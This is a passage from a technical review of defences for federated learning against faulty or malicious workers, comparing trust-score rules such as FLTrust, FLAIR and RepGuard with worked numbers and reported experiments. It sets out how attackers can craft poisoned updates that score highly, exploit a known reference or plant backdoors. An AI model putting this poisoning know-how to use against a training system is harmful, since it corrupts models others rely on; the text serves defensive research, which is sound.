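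The new method converged, while three earlier methods diverged. One of these, WLA, uses the node's own vector as the reference. In nine rounds out of ten, the four copying attackers sent almost exactly that vector, so WLA gave them the largest weights. The new method compares a copy with what all the neighbours sent. It also counts past jumps, discounted by a factor λ each round. The researchers set λ to 29/30, so a jump of 100 still counts for 71 when the next one arrives ten rounds later.

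The other two methods failed because the researchers had set them to expect at most one faulty neighbour per node, and one node had two. This shows the risk of having to choose that number in advance. The theorem guarantees exact agreement only if the faulty vectors are far enough from the honest ones. The copied vectors were much too close to meet that condition, so the experiment went better than the theorem guarantees.

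This still tests only consensus. In training, each node also keeps moving toward the best fit for its own data, so honest nodes with different data may never agree closely enough for their discrepancies to disappear.

### Electing a leader

A group without a permanent server can appoint one of its members to combine the reports for a round. *PoCQ* (2026) selects this leader by lottery, with each node's chance proportional to its reputation. Always choosing the node with the highest reputation would let one node run the network. The winner publishes a proof that lets any other node check the draw.

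A lottery will sometimes choose a faulty leader. If eight honest nodes each have a reputation of 0.9 and two faulty ones have 0.3, a faulty node leads about one round in 13. Over 30 rounds, the chance that a faulty node leads at least once is about 91%.

The harm depends on what the leader controls. Suppose four workers report 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 0, and the 0 is faulty. The leader's report is the reference, and a report at distance d from it gets weight 1/(1 + d²).

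| Leader's report | Weight of 2.9 | Weight of 3.0 | Weight of 3.1 | Weight of 0 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 2.90 |
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.69 |

A plain average would give 2.25. Weighting improves on this when the leader is honest, but gives a much worse result when the leader is faulty, because the three honest workers are then the ones who deviate from the reference.

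The damage can outlast the round if the weights also update reputations. Suppose the honest workers have reputations of 0.8, the faulty one has 0.2, and the group uses an exponential average with β = 0.9. The faulty worker has a 7.7% chance of leading the next round. If it leads, the honest reputations fall to about 0.73, its own rises to 0.28, and its chance of leading again rises to 11.3%. If an honest worker leads instead, that chance falls only to 7.2%. The chance still falls on average because honest workers lead most rounds, but the faulty worker could gain a lasting advantage by leading a few early ones.

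*A Decentralized Federated Learning using Reputation*, by Chakraborty and Boudguiga, takes its reference from the workers' reports instead of the leader's parameters. The leader calculates a trimmed mean of the encrypted reports and changes each worker's reputation by +2, +1, −1 or −2, depending on its distance from that mean. A random shuffle that anyone can check picks the next leader from the workers with the highest reputations. After a leader serves, its reputation returns to 1, the starting value for newcomers, so that others get a turn. This also erases a good leader's record, which makes reputation less useful for weighting reports.

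The leader must also prove that it did the calculations correctly. A worker that suspects the leader of lowering its reputation unfairly can publish its report, and the others can repeat the calculation. If the leader cheated, they stop the round and exclude it. If the leader fails to respond in time, they exclude it and choose another. Chakraborty and Boudguiga present the scheme as theoretical and have not tested it. Its proofs would be of limited use if the leader's own report were the reference, because they verify the calculation but not the data used in it.

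A leader may also choose who takes part. In the system that Jia and colleagues designed, the node that starts a round ranks the others by a score in which reputation counts for 30% and hardware, current load and network delay make up the rest. Good hardware, a light load and a short delay can therefore outweigh a lower reputation. For example, an idle node with ideal hardware, no delay and a reputation of 0.4 scores 0.82, while a node with a reputation of 0.9 scores 0.66 if its hardware rating is 0.6 and its load and delay are both 0.5.

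### How demanding is an honest majority?

A reference taken from the group depends on the reports it is supposed to judge, so the need for an honest majority returns.

Without a server, most of each honest node's neighbours must be honest. *Screen Before You Fetch* (2025), which filters neighbours' models by similarity, assumes this, as do Huang and colleagues. The assumption can hold when most of the network is faulty, as the Wi-Fi test showed, and can fail when most of the network is honest. If 20% of nodes are faulty and each node has five randomly chosen neighbours, about 6% of nodes have mostly faulty neighbours, compared with about 0.4% if each node has 15. An attacker who can choose which nodes to corrupt needs only three to form a majority around a node with five neighbours.

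Supporters of group references can reply that these conditions are often realistic. In a federation of named institutions, an attacker would have to corrupt more than half of the members, and each member can choose to connect to many others. Using trusted data also requires trusting whoever supplies it, because they can influence which way the model moves. A group reference does not require anyone to rely on a private dataset that only the server can inspect. This reply is much weaker for a network that anyone can join, because one attacker can add many workers.

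Ebron and colleagues compared the two approaches on handwritten digits, with ten workers in each round. When four of them multiplied their updates by ten, FedTruth learned more slowly but still reached 80% accuracy within 100 rounds, while FLTrust was unaffected. FLTrust also did better when three workers did this and 95% of each worker's data came from one class. But when three attackers planted a backdoor using unusual handwritten digits, the backdoor worked about 20% of the time under FLTrust and less than 10% of the time under FedTruth. The researchers suspect that FLTrust did worse there because 80% of each worker's data came from one class.

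## When honest reports resemble the reference

Any rule that compares reports with a reference can give a low score to a faulty worker, but also to an honest worker whose data differ from the trusted data or whose report is mostly noise.

Suppose half of the honest workers hold one kind of data and report the update (1, 0), while the other half hold another kind and report (0, 1). The best update for everyone's data is the average, (0.5, 0.5). If the trusted data contains both kinds equally, g0 is also (0.5, 0.5). Both groups then get an FLTrust score of 0.71, and the aggregate points in the right direction. If the trusted data contains only the first kind, g0 is (1, 0). The second group then scores 0, just as a faulty worker that sent (0, 1) would, and the model learns nothing from that group's data.

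### How accurate the reference must be

FLTrust scores each report by its clipped cosine with g0 and rescales it to the length of g0. A short derivation from this rule gives a condition on the accuracy of g0 that Cao and colleagues do not state.

Let u be the true downhill direction, which is the negative gradient of the loss on all the honest workers' data, and let e be the error in the reference, so that g0 = u + e. Let c̄ be the sum of the squared scores divided by the sum of the scores. As explained earlier, the aggregate g has a component of c̄‖g0‖ along g0, so

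g · g0 = c̄‖g0‖².

Since u = g0 − e, it follows that

g · u = c̄‖g0‖² − g · e.

The last term is at most ‖g‖ times ‖e‖, and g is no longer than g0, so

g · u ≥ ‖g0‖(c̄‖g0‖ − ‖e‖).

If ‖e‖ < c̄‖g0‖, the right-hand side is positive and a small enough step along g lowers the true loss, however many workers are faulty. In the earlier example with four reports, c̄ was 0.78, so g0 could be wrong by up to 78% of its length. Perifanis and Pavlidis measured honest scores of about 0.4, which would make the limit about 40%.

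The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It covers the case where the error points in the same direction as the aggregate, but random errors in a large model are usually almost at right angles to it. The condition also assumes that the aggregate is as long as g0. In the four-report example, using its actual length raises the permitted error from 78% to more than 99%.

A systematic error eventually violates the condition, because g0 shrinks during training while the error does not. In the one-number model, g0 always differs from the honest average by 0.05, so the condition holds until w falls to 2.10. The steps still help after that, until w reaches 2.05, where g0 is zero and training stops.

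Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, proved a related result for a rule that scores reports by their inner product with the trusted gradient, minus a penalty for length. They assume that the squared error of the reference is at most η0 + η1‖∇F‖², where ∇F is the true gradient and η1 is less than 1. Their bound on the average of ‖∇F‖² then includes the term 2η0/(1 − η1), which neither more rounds nor smaller steps can remove. The term for differences between honest workers is proportional to the step size, so smaller steps shrink it, whereas the corresponding term in BANT's theorem was a permanent floor. According to this analysis, a reference that misrepresents the honest average does more lasting harm than differences between honest workers.

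### Why honest scores fall during training

Random noise lowers honest scores even when the reference has no systematic error. Suppose that an honest report is the true gradient plus noise with total variance v, and that g0 is the true gradient plus independent noise with total variance v0. Let G be the squared length of the true gradient. The noise tends to cancel in the inner product, which is about G, but it adds to the squared lengths, which are about G + v and G + v0. The cosine is therefore approximately

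G / √((G + v)(G + v0)).

The table uses v = 4 and v0 = 1, so the reference's error has a typical length of 1. The last column gives the largest error that the descent condition permits if every worker has the cosine in the second column.

| G | Honest cosine | Largest permitted error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 2.67 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

As training converges, G shrinks but the noise remains, so honest scores fall. The condition fails once G drops below about 2.6. Since the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of examples, restoring the condition would take more than 5 times as much trusted data at G = 1 and more than 400 times as much at G = 0.1. Without the condition, the server can no longer rely on the scores alone to keep reducing the loss, but training can still make progress if most workers are honest, because their independent errors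 tend to cancel.

In *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning*, Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues (2026) observed such a fall while training a model on handwritten digits. They had 30 workers with differing data, five of them faulty, and drew ten in each round. A worker's score was 100 times the cosine between its report and the plain average of the round's reports. Honest workers' scores averaged 72.1 in the first five rounds and 28.0 in rounds 16 to 20. Each report made up a tenth of the average it was compared with, which raised its score, so honest scores would probably have fallen further against an independent reference.

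A general fall in scores leaves FLTrust's relative weights unchanged, but it can push honest workers below a fixed threshold. Sendros and colleagues tested one system that rewarded only workers scoring at least 50. In the run they describe in detail, seven to nine of the ten workers passed in each of the first five rounds, but no honest worker passed in the last four.

Workers can reduce the noise by computing each report from more examples, and the server can average scores over many rounds. Neither helps when an honest worker's data differ permanently from the other workers' data, because that worker's expected gradient differs from the overall one.

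### Does the number of parameters matter?

Zuo and colleagues cite a textbook, rather than measurements of honest reports, for their claim that cosines vanish in large models. The formula above suggests a narrower claim, that a larger model lowers honest scores only if it makes the gradient noisier relative to its length. If a developer doubles a model's size with parameters that carry as much signal and noise as the existing ones, then G, v and v0 all double, and the cosine stays at 0.32. If the new parameters add the same noise but no signal, the cosine falls to 0.19.

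H+, their method, replaces the cosine with the average of

|x| / (|x| + |y − x|),

where x is an entry of the reference and y is the matching entry of the report. This equals 1 when the entries match and approaches 0 when the noise is much larger than x, so noise lowers this measure too. H+ copes with low values because it only ranks the workers. But its results still depend on how similar the workers' data are. On Tiny-ImageNet with 60% of workers faulty, its accuracy fell by between 2.5 and 5.5 percentage points, depending on the attack, when the researchers made the workers' data more unequal.

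Work on compression also suggests that high dimension alone does not destroy the comparison. Shestakov and colleagues make each vector much shorter by multiplying it by a random matrix. With high probability, this changes the cosine between two vectors by at most about ε. The required length is proportional to 1/ε² and does not depend on the model's size. If honest cosines fall from 0.3 to 0.03, the server therefore needs compressed vectors 100 times as long to measure them with the same relative precision. Copying randomly chosen entries has no such guarantee because it can miss the few that matter, and the random segments in H+ have the same weakness.

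### When the trusted data over-represents one class

Cao and colleagues tested systematic errors by taking a growing share of the 100 trusted examples from a single class. For a ten-class problem, a share of 0.1 makes the trusted data balanced, while a share of 0.8 gives 80 examples of one class and about two of each of the others. The table gives FLTrust's error on CIFAR-10 and on the unevenly divided digits, with no attack and under the attack designed against FLTrust.

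| Share of one class | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack | Digits, no attack | Digits, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

FLTrust tolerated a moderate bias. On CIFAR-10, however, a share of 0.8 reduced it to random guessing even though every worker was honest.

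The results at intermediate shares are more worrying for an operator, because a biased reference can seem adequate until someone attacks. With a share of 0.6, the adaptive attack raised the error from 0.15 to 0.90 on pictures of clothing and from 0.13 to 0.89 on tissue images. So good accuracy in a trial with honest workers is poor evidence that the trusted data is representative enough.

Differences between workers' data sometimes helped. With a share of 0.6, the Krum attack raised the error to 0.89 on the evenly divided digits but only to 0.12 on the unevenly divided ones. This may be because uneven division gives some honest workers the same bias as the trusted data, so their reports still score well. When all workers have balanced data, none closely matches a biased reference.

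FLTrust's convergence proof covers neither kind of mismatch because it assumes that the server and all the workers draw their data from the same distribution.

### A separate reference for each group

If no single reference suits all workers, the server can divide them into groups with similar data. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) gives each group its own trusted dataset and an intermediate server that runs FLTrust within the group. A central server then combines the groups' results by plain averaging or with SCAFFOLD, which corrects for each group's updates drifting toward its own data.

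The experiment divided CIFAR-10 among 100 workers, 20 of them malicious. Half of each worker's images came from one class, and the ten workers with the same main class formed a group. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Attack | FLTrust | FoggyTrust, averaging | FoggyTrust, SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 54.0 | 55.0 |
| Wrong labels | 52.8 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| Krum attack | 32.1 | 48.4 | 49.2 |
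| Trim attack | 32.6 | 51.7 | 52.3 |

The gains under the Krum and Trim attacks are large, but FoggyTrust had ten times as much trusted data as FLTrust, with 100 examples for each group. Rassou and Gonzalez also tested FoggyTrust on handwritten digits with 100 examples divided among the ten groups. Without an attack, its accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 96.3% for the full version, while FLTrust reached 95.2% with the same total amount of trusted data. FLTrust's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 53.3%, far below the 82% that Cao and colleagues reported, and Rassou and Gonzalez could not reproduce the higher figure.

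Small groups create another risk. If the 20 malicious workers were spread at random, about one group in nine would contain four or more. Rassou and Gonzalez partly attribute the poorer results with wrong labels to the small number of workers per group. The operator must also know which workers belong together. The researchers knew this in the CIFAR-10 test because they had divided the data themselves.

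Rassou and Gonzalez also tried a more realistic grouping, using photographs from automatic cameras in three African wildlife areas (a semi-desert, a savanna and a grassland), with ten workers in each. The Trim attack cut FLTrust's accuracy from 63.8% to 43.0%, but FoggyTrust's only from 64.6% to 60.3%. Plain averaging did better than either method, whether there was no attack, a Trim attack or wrong labels. They point out that light, weather and camera position vary within each area, so workers in the same group could still have very different data. They trained for only 200 rounds, so it is hard to know whether the ranking would last.

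### Making honest updates more alike

*FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changes the workers' training so that honest updates differ less. Each worker combines its usual gradient with one computed after a small step that increases the loss, which is meant to steer training toward flatter regions. Another term pulls the worker's parameters toward the shared model, and a running correction offsets the drift from earlier rounds. An outside organisation holds the trusted data and scores the updates, so the server needs none.

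The researchers compared FL-OA with FLTrust on CIFAR-10, using 100 workers and drawing 20 in each round. The table shows accuracy in per cent when no workers are faulty and when half send random numbers.

| Workers' data | FLTrust, none faulty | FLTrust, half faulty | FL-OA, none faulty | FL-OA, half faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly divided | 81.5 | 49.9 | 85.8 | 73.6 |
| Moderately unequal | 79.5 | 46.3 | 84.6 | 71.2 |
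| Very unequal | 74.0 | 34.4 | 79.5 | 63.0 |

FLTrust's accuracy falls as the data become more unequal, with or without an attack, but it is less clear that unequal data make the attacks more harmful. When faulty workers sent random numbers, FLTrust lost 31.6 points with evenly divided data and 39.6 with very unequal data. When they reversed the signs of half their parameters, it lost about 14 points in all three settings. It is hard to explain why random numbers did so much damage with evenly divided data, since in a model of this size their cosines with g0 should be close to zero.

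In the very unequal setting, the trusted data was biased too. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, 79% of the 382 trusted images came from one class. FLTrust still reached 74% accuracy without an attack, whereas it had failed completely in Cao and colleagues' test, where 80% of the trusted data came from one class. The two experiments used different networks, amounts of trusted data and training procedures, so neither result shows how much bias is safe in general.

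FL-OA's higher accuracy comes partly from better training, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. To isolate the effect of the scores, they also ran the same training with plain averaging. With very unequal data and no faulty workers, averaging reached 79.6% and FL-OA 79.5%. When half the workers reversed signs, the figures were 55.4% and 68.0%, and when 70% did so, they were 15.7% and 61.0%. The scores therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points when everyone was honest, even though the workers' data differed greatly. Accuracy could still have fallen on classes that only a few workers hold without much change in the overall figure.

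FL-OA also scores each update on only 30% of its parameters, favouring those with large changes and those whose size differs most from the median across workers. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, this raised accuracy from 35.6% to 39.4% when half the workers sent random numbers and the data were very unequal. Removing both changes to the workers' training lowered accuracy more, to 29.3%.

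In the same test with a larger network, selecting parameters gained 2.4 points instead of 3.8. Under Neurotoxin, an attack that changes only some of the parameters, selection raised the smaller network's accuracy by 3 points but lowered the larger one's by 0.9. Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of selection to the difficulty of comparing vectors in high dimensions, but if that were the main reason, the larger network should benefit more.

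FL-OA reached only 58.6% accuracy without an attack when each worker held just two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, even though the trusted data covered all ten. Zhang and colleagues give no result for plain averaging in this test, so the scores may not be the cause of the low accuracy. Using an outside organisation also has drawbacks. It receives every update, the server must trust it to score them honestly, and a round took about 7.5 minutes, compared with 4.1 for FLTrust.

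### When trust scores help against backdoors

*When Does Trust Help?* tests trust scores in network intrusion detection. Ten workers trained a classifier, and in the standard setting two of them were faulty. The faulty workers reversed their updates and planted a backdoor by adding a fixed amount to certain features of the traffic data and labelling the result as harmless. An intruder could then make the same change to escape detection. The server had at least 1,024 trusted examples, separate from the workers' data. The researchers ran each setting six times.

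They also designed a rule called RepGuard, which compares how each worker's model and a model trained on the trusted data respond to the trusted examples, rather than comparing updates. Each worker's score combines the similarity of the two models' internal features, the similarity of their outputs, and the worker's accuracy. The server drops the lowest-scoring workers, four out of ten in the standard setting, and mixes its own update into the average of the rest.

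The next table shows how often the backdoor worked on the largest of the three datasets.

| Differences between workers' data | Plain averaging | FLTrust | RepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 100% | 86% | 48% |
| Large | 92% | 99% | 64% |
| Moderate | 98% | 98% | 58% |
| Small | 98% | 98% | 94% |

The scores barely helped in the last row, where they should have worked best if differences between honest workers were the main obstacle. The trend is only weak evidence, because results varied widely between runs. RepGuard's 48%, for example, has a standard deviation of 31 percentage points.

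The size of the trigger had a clearer effect. With a trigger of 0.5, the backdoor worked 40% of the time under plain averaging, 23% under FLTrust and 10% under RepGuard. With a trigger of 2 or more, it worked almost every time under all three. A larger trigger is probably easier for the model to learn, so giving the faulty workers even a small weight is enough for the backdoor to work.

Trust scores did protect ordinary accuracy, measured by macro-F1, which gives rare and common types of traffic equal weight and is 1 for a perfect classifier. With a trigger of 5, macro-F1 was 0.30 under plain averaging, 0.63 under FLTrust and 0.68 under RepGuard, but the backdoor worked at least 93% of the time under each. On another dataset, however, FLTrust cut the success rate of the same large trigger from 99.9% to 58.6%.

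Mixing in the server's own update was an important part of RepGuard. Without it, the backdoor's success rate rose from 49% to 71% in a test with a trigger of 1. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, adding the server's update, g0, to the average made FLTrust worse, but their server had only 100 trusted examples.

RepGuard improved most when the researchers let it test each worker's model with the attacker's exact trigger, which a real server would not normally have. This cut the backdoor's success rate from 49% to 12%. The researchers argue that much of the success reported for earlier defences of this kind depended on the same advantage, and they recommend that future tests withhold the trigger from the server and try triggers of several sizes.

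## How a faulty worker can earn a high score in a single round

Giving a faulty worker a high score is worse than giving an honest worker a low one, because it can do damage rather than only waste data. Some argue that a report that agrees with the trusted gradient must help the model, so a faulty worker can gain influence only by doing useful work. Critics reply that a single score captures little about a vector with thousands or millions of entries, and that a report can agree with the trusted gradient and still do harm.

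FLTrust's formula determines how far a faulty worker can push sideways, at a right angle to g0. A report whose cosine with g0 is c gets a score of c. After rescaling, the report has a part of length c‖g0‖ along g0 and a sideways part of length √(1 − c²)‖g0‖. The server multiplies the whole report by c, so the sideways push is proportional to c√(1 − c²).

| Angle with g0 | Score | Sideways part | Score × sideways part |
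|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A copy of g0 gets the highest possible score but pushes only in the trusted direction, while a report at a right angle to g0 gets no weight. If the total weight of all the reports is held fixed, the sideways push is greatest at 45 degrees. In practice, a lower score also reduces that total, by which the server divides, so the peak moves to a slightly wider angle but is hardly any higher.

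The effect of such reports on the model depends on the honest workers' scores. Suppose 20 of 100 workers send the same report at 45 degrees to g0, so that their scores add up to 14.1. If the 80 honest workers each have a cosine of 0.8, their scores add up to 64, and the faulty workers hold 18% of the weight. If the honest cosines are only 0.2, the honest total falls to 16 and the faulty share rises to 47%. The third column of the next table assumes that the honest workers' sideways parts cancel. The last column gives the share of workers that would have to be faulty to hold half the weight.

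| Honest cosine | Weight held by 20 faulty workers | Angle between the aggregate and g0 | Faulty workers needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 18% | 9° | 53% |
| 0.4 | 31% | 24° | 36% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 37° | 22% |

The faulty workers behave the same way in every row, so their extra influence comes entirely from weak agreement between the honest reports and the reference. Noise lowers their cosine similarity as training converges, so the risk of faulty workers gaining extra influence grows.

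In Perifanis and Pavlidis's experiment, honest workers' scores were close to those in the table's middle row, but malicious workers scored far below 0.71 because they did not tailor their reports to the reference. The table therefore describes well-informed attackers.

Cao and Lai's distance filter limits the sideways push more tightly. In the last row, the aggregate's sideways part is 0.33 times the length of g0. With ξ = 0.267, the filter would keep that part below 0.27 times the length of g0 even if every worker were faulty. However, the filter would also reject most of the reports from honest workers when they are as noisy as these.

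### Harm that the trusted data does not measure

Even at 37 degrees from the trusted direction, the aggregate points mostly along it, so a small enough step lowers the trusted loss. The harm is in whatever the trusted data does not measure.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and w₂ affects only a rare class that is missing from the trusted data. The loss on everyone's data is ½(w₁² + w₂²), but the trusted loss is only ½w₁². At w = (4, 0), the model already handles the rare class perfectly, and g0 is (4, 0). An honest worker reports the gradient (4, 0), while a faulty one reports (4, 4), which is at 45 degrees to g0.

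With a step size of 0.1, either report moves w₁ to 3.6 and lowers the trusted loss from 8 to 6.48. Zeno would score the honest report at 1.512 and the faulty one at 1.504, using the length penalty from its experiments. But the faulty report also moves w₂ to −0.4, which raises the loss on the rare class from 0 to 0.08. The total loss still falls, to 6.56, so an operator who watched only the total would see progress.

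Adding the rare class to the trusted data would largely solve this problem. The trusted gradient after the faulty step would then be (3.6, −0.4), and its second entry would push w₂ back toward 0.

A backdoor is harder to cover this way because the server does not have the trigger. The trusted examples do not contain it, so the model's response to the trigger has little effect on the trusted loss. This would explain why the backdoor worked far less often once RepGuard could test models with the attacker's exact trigger.

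Wang, Hu and Zou (2023), in *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?*, found that harmful updates can pass tests of distance, angle and length. They suggest scoring each report on a random subset of its parameters, so that workers cannot know which entries will count. However, if a sideways push is spread evenly over all the parameters, a large random subset will have about the same cosine as the whole report.

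### Why the reference must stay secret

In *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, Zhao and Wan design an estimator that combines trusted data with untrusted reports. They assume that attackers know the algorithm and the distribution of the data but have not seen the trusted data, and they give a simple argument for why they need this assumption.

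Suppose the true mean is 3 but the trusted data gives a reference of 2.5. Half the workers are honest and report 3. The other half are faulty, know the reference, and report 2. Both groups are exactly 0.5 away from the reference, so any score based on distance gives them equal weight, and the weighted average is 2.5, which the server already had from the trusted data.

Faulty workers can score as high as honest ones even when honest reports vary. Suppose the reference is 2.5, the honest reports are 2.9 and 3.1, and the faulty reports are 2.1 and 1.9. The two groups are mirror images around the reference, so no one can tell from the reference and the reports which group is honest.

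Suppose that for every honest report there is a faulty one with the same length and the same cosine with the trusted gradient g0, but with the opposite component perpendicular to g0. FLTrust gives the two reports equal weight, so their perpendicular components cancel. The aggregate is then parallel to g0, and the reports have no effect on the direction of the model's update.

If the reference is secret, the attackers do not know which way it errs. In the example, the trusted data could just as easily have given 3.5. Reports of 2 would then be 1.5 away from the reference, while honest reports would still be 0.5 away. Guessing is even harder in a large model, where a randomly guessed direction is almost certain to be nearly at a right angle to the reference's error. Ignoring noise in the honest reports, a false report based on that guess would be about √5, or 2.2, times as far from the reference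 as an honest one.

Zhao and Wan consider secrecy practical because the server needs only a small dataset from a source that the attackers cannot inspect. Some of the systems described earlier use data that attackers could inspect. Jia and colleagues' network uses a public set of images to score reports, and the hospital experiment with BANT used recordings from a public collection.

Even if the server keeps its trusted examples private, the new parameters it sends out in every round depend on g0. If it uses the same examples throughout training, the workers may gradually be able to infer something about them. Drawing fresh examples in every round, as in Zeno, makes this harder, but workers may still be able to exploit a lasting bias in the pool from which the server draws.

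Secrecy also hides only the error in the reference, not the true gradient. In the earlier example with noisy reports, when the squared length of the true gradient was 1, honest reports had a cosine of 0.32 with g0, while the true gradient would have a cosine of 0.71. Without seeing any trusted data, colluding workers with plenty of clean data could estimate the true gradient well enough to score more than twice as high as honest workers. Even a report tilted 45 degrees away from the true gradient in a random direction would score about 0.5. Honest workers can narrow this gap by computing each report from more examples.

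### The attack designed against FLTrust

When Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust, their attackers knew g0, every honest report and every score. In each round, the attackers searched for harmful reports with the same kind of optimisation as the Krum and Trim attacks, but targeted FLTrust's own rule. The table gives FLTrust's error with no attack and with 20% of the workers malicious. The last column gives the share of malicious workers at which FLTrust's error was still close to that of plain averaging without an attack.

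| Dataset | No attack | 20% malicious | Share tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, evenly divided | 0.04 | 0.04 | Over 60% |
| Digits, unevenly divided | 0.05 | 0.06 | Over 40% |
| Pictures of clothing | 0.11 | 0.14 | Up to 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.18 | 0.20 | Up to 60% |
| Smartphone sensors | 0.04 | 0.05 | Up to 40% |
| Tissue images | 0.10 | 0.13 | Over 40% |

These are strong results against attackers with complete information, but the attack may not have been the worst possible. With 20% of the workers malicious, FLTrust's error on all six datasets was the same to two decimal places as its error under the older Trim attack. The search for a stronger attack started from the Trim attack's reports and took only 100 random steps for each report, though most of the models had more than 100,000 parameters. It may have found little improvement, although Cao and colleagues say they chose these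 settings so that the search would converge.

The search found reports that did much more harm when the reference was poor. When 60% of the trusted pictures of clothing came from one class, FLTrust's error was 0.21 under the Trim attack and 0.90 under the attack designed against FLTrust. This fits the geometry because a biased reference tends to agree less with honest reports.

The mirror argument gives another reason to doubt that this was the worst case. If half the workers sent mirror images of the honest reports, FLTrust would do no better than training on the trusted data alone, which gave an error of 0.21 on handwritten digits. Yet on the evenly divided digits, FLTrust's error was only 0.04 with 60% of the workers malicious. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. The 40% to 60% range therefore describes FLTrust's performance against one well-informed attack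 and doesn't guarantee that it can tolerate that many malicious workers.

### Why FLTrust failed in another test

*FLAIR*, by Sharma, Chen and colleagues, is much less favourable to FLTrust and lists it among the defences that fail when 20% to 30% of the workers are malicious. The table shows accuracy in per cent from the paper's main experiments, in which 20% of the workers were malicious. FEMNIST is a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes, divided among workers by writer.

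| Rule and attack | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 92.5 | 71.2 | 83.6 |
| Plain averaging, Trim attack | 65.3 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| FLTrust, no attack | 87.7 | 68.1 | 82.7 |
| FLTrust, Krum attack | 82.5 | 65.3 | 79.5 |
| FLTrust, Trim attack | 34.2 | 64.2 | 79.3 |
| FLAIR, Trim attack | 90.6 | 67.7 | 82.5 |

FLTrust failed badly only on the digit dataset under the Trim attack, where it did much worse than plain averaging. It held up on the other image datasets and in a text experiment.

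The attack alone cannot explain the failure. Cao and colleagues had tested the Trim attack on the same digits, with the same share of malicious workers and the data divided about as unevenly, and FLTrust's error was only 0.06. Sharma and colleagues used a re-implementation of FLTrust, a larger step size and 500 rounds of training instead of 2,000. Without an attack, their version was already about seven percentage points less accurate than the original.

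Their measurements of the weights suggest that the failure more likely came from a poor reference than from an especially powerful attack. Without an attack, FLTrust gave more than a negligible weight to only 48% of the honest workers, on average over 500 rounds. A reference unrelated to the honest reports would give a similar figure, because about half of all random cosines are positive. Under the Trim attack, 45% of honest workers and 52% of malicious ones received more than a negligible weight. The honest workers' reports must have agreed only very weakly with the reference, and a coordinated minority has the most influence when that agreement is weak.

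Sharma and colleagues' own rule, FLAIR, uses the direction in which the shared model moved in the previous round as its reference, instead of trusted data. The server gives each report a flip-score, which is the sum of the squares of the entries whose signs are opposite to that direction. If the model last moved in the direction (+, +, −) and a worker reports (0.3, −0.2, −0.1), only the second entry has the opposite sign, so the flip-score is (−0.2)² = 0.04.

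The server penalises the workers with the highest flip-scores because they oppose the previous step. It also penalises those with the lowest, in case the previous step was poisoned and they are supporting it. At each end, it penalises a number of workers equal to an upper limit on how many are faulty. If that limit is 20 out of 100, each penalised worker loses 0.6 points of reputation and every other worker gains 0.4. Old reputations shrink by 1% per round, and each worker's weight is proportional to e raised to the power of its reputation. After ten rounds, a worker that was always rewarded has more than 10,000 times the weight of one that was always penalised.

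FLAIR stayed stable on the digits until about 45% of the workers were malicious. It reached about 90% accuracy when 20% were malicious and knew the rule, its recent thresholds and their own weights. The limit on faulty workers must be less than half the total, and the server penalises 40 of the 100 workers in every round even if all are honest. On CIFAR-10 without an attack, FLAIR reached 66.9% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for plain averaging. Under the Krum attack it reached 61.3%, four points less than FLTrust.

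### A wider comparison of attacks and defences

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 17 defences against 15 attacks on two image datasets, with two training procedures and with the data divided both evenly and unevenly. The first two rows of the table give average accuracy under attacks that manipulate the reports, mostly to ruin the model. The last two give the average success rate of targeted attacks, most of which plant backdoors. The DnC rule finds the direction in which the reports vary most and drops the outliers in that direction.

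| Average result, per cent | Plain averaging | MultiKrum | DnC | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, digits | 62.4 | 57.2 | 83.3 | 92.0 |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 57.2 | 64.6 | 69.8 | 72.0 |
| Success of targeted attacks, digits | 76.7 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 18.8 |
| Success of targeted attacks, CIFAR-10 | 57.9 | 8.6 | 17.6 | 46.3 |

FLTrust had the highest average accuracy of all 17 defences on both datasets. On the digit dataset, Zhang and colleagues also increased the number of malicious workers from 5 to 24 out of 50. Under three of the strongest attacks on accuracy, FLTrust's accuracy fell by about 1%, while Krum's fell by about 35%.

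Against targeted attacks, FLTrust did best of all on the digits, but on CIFAR-10 the attacks worked 46.3% of the time. The average success rate was between 45% and 49% for every combination of training procedure and data division, so differences between workers' data do not explain this. A more likely explanation is that FLTrust gives some weight to every report with a positive cosine, whereas MultiKrum leaves out the reports farthest from the rest. Partly poisoned reports can agree with g0 and still stand out from the other workers' reports, so MultiKrum can exclude reports that FLTrust counts.

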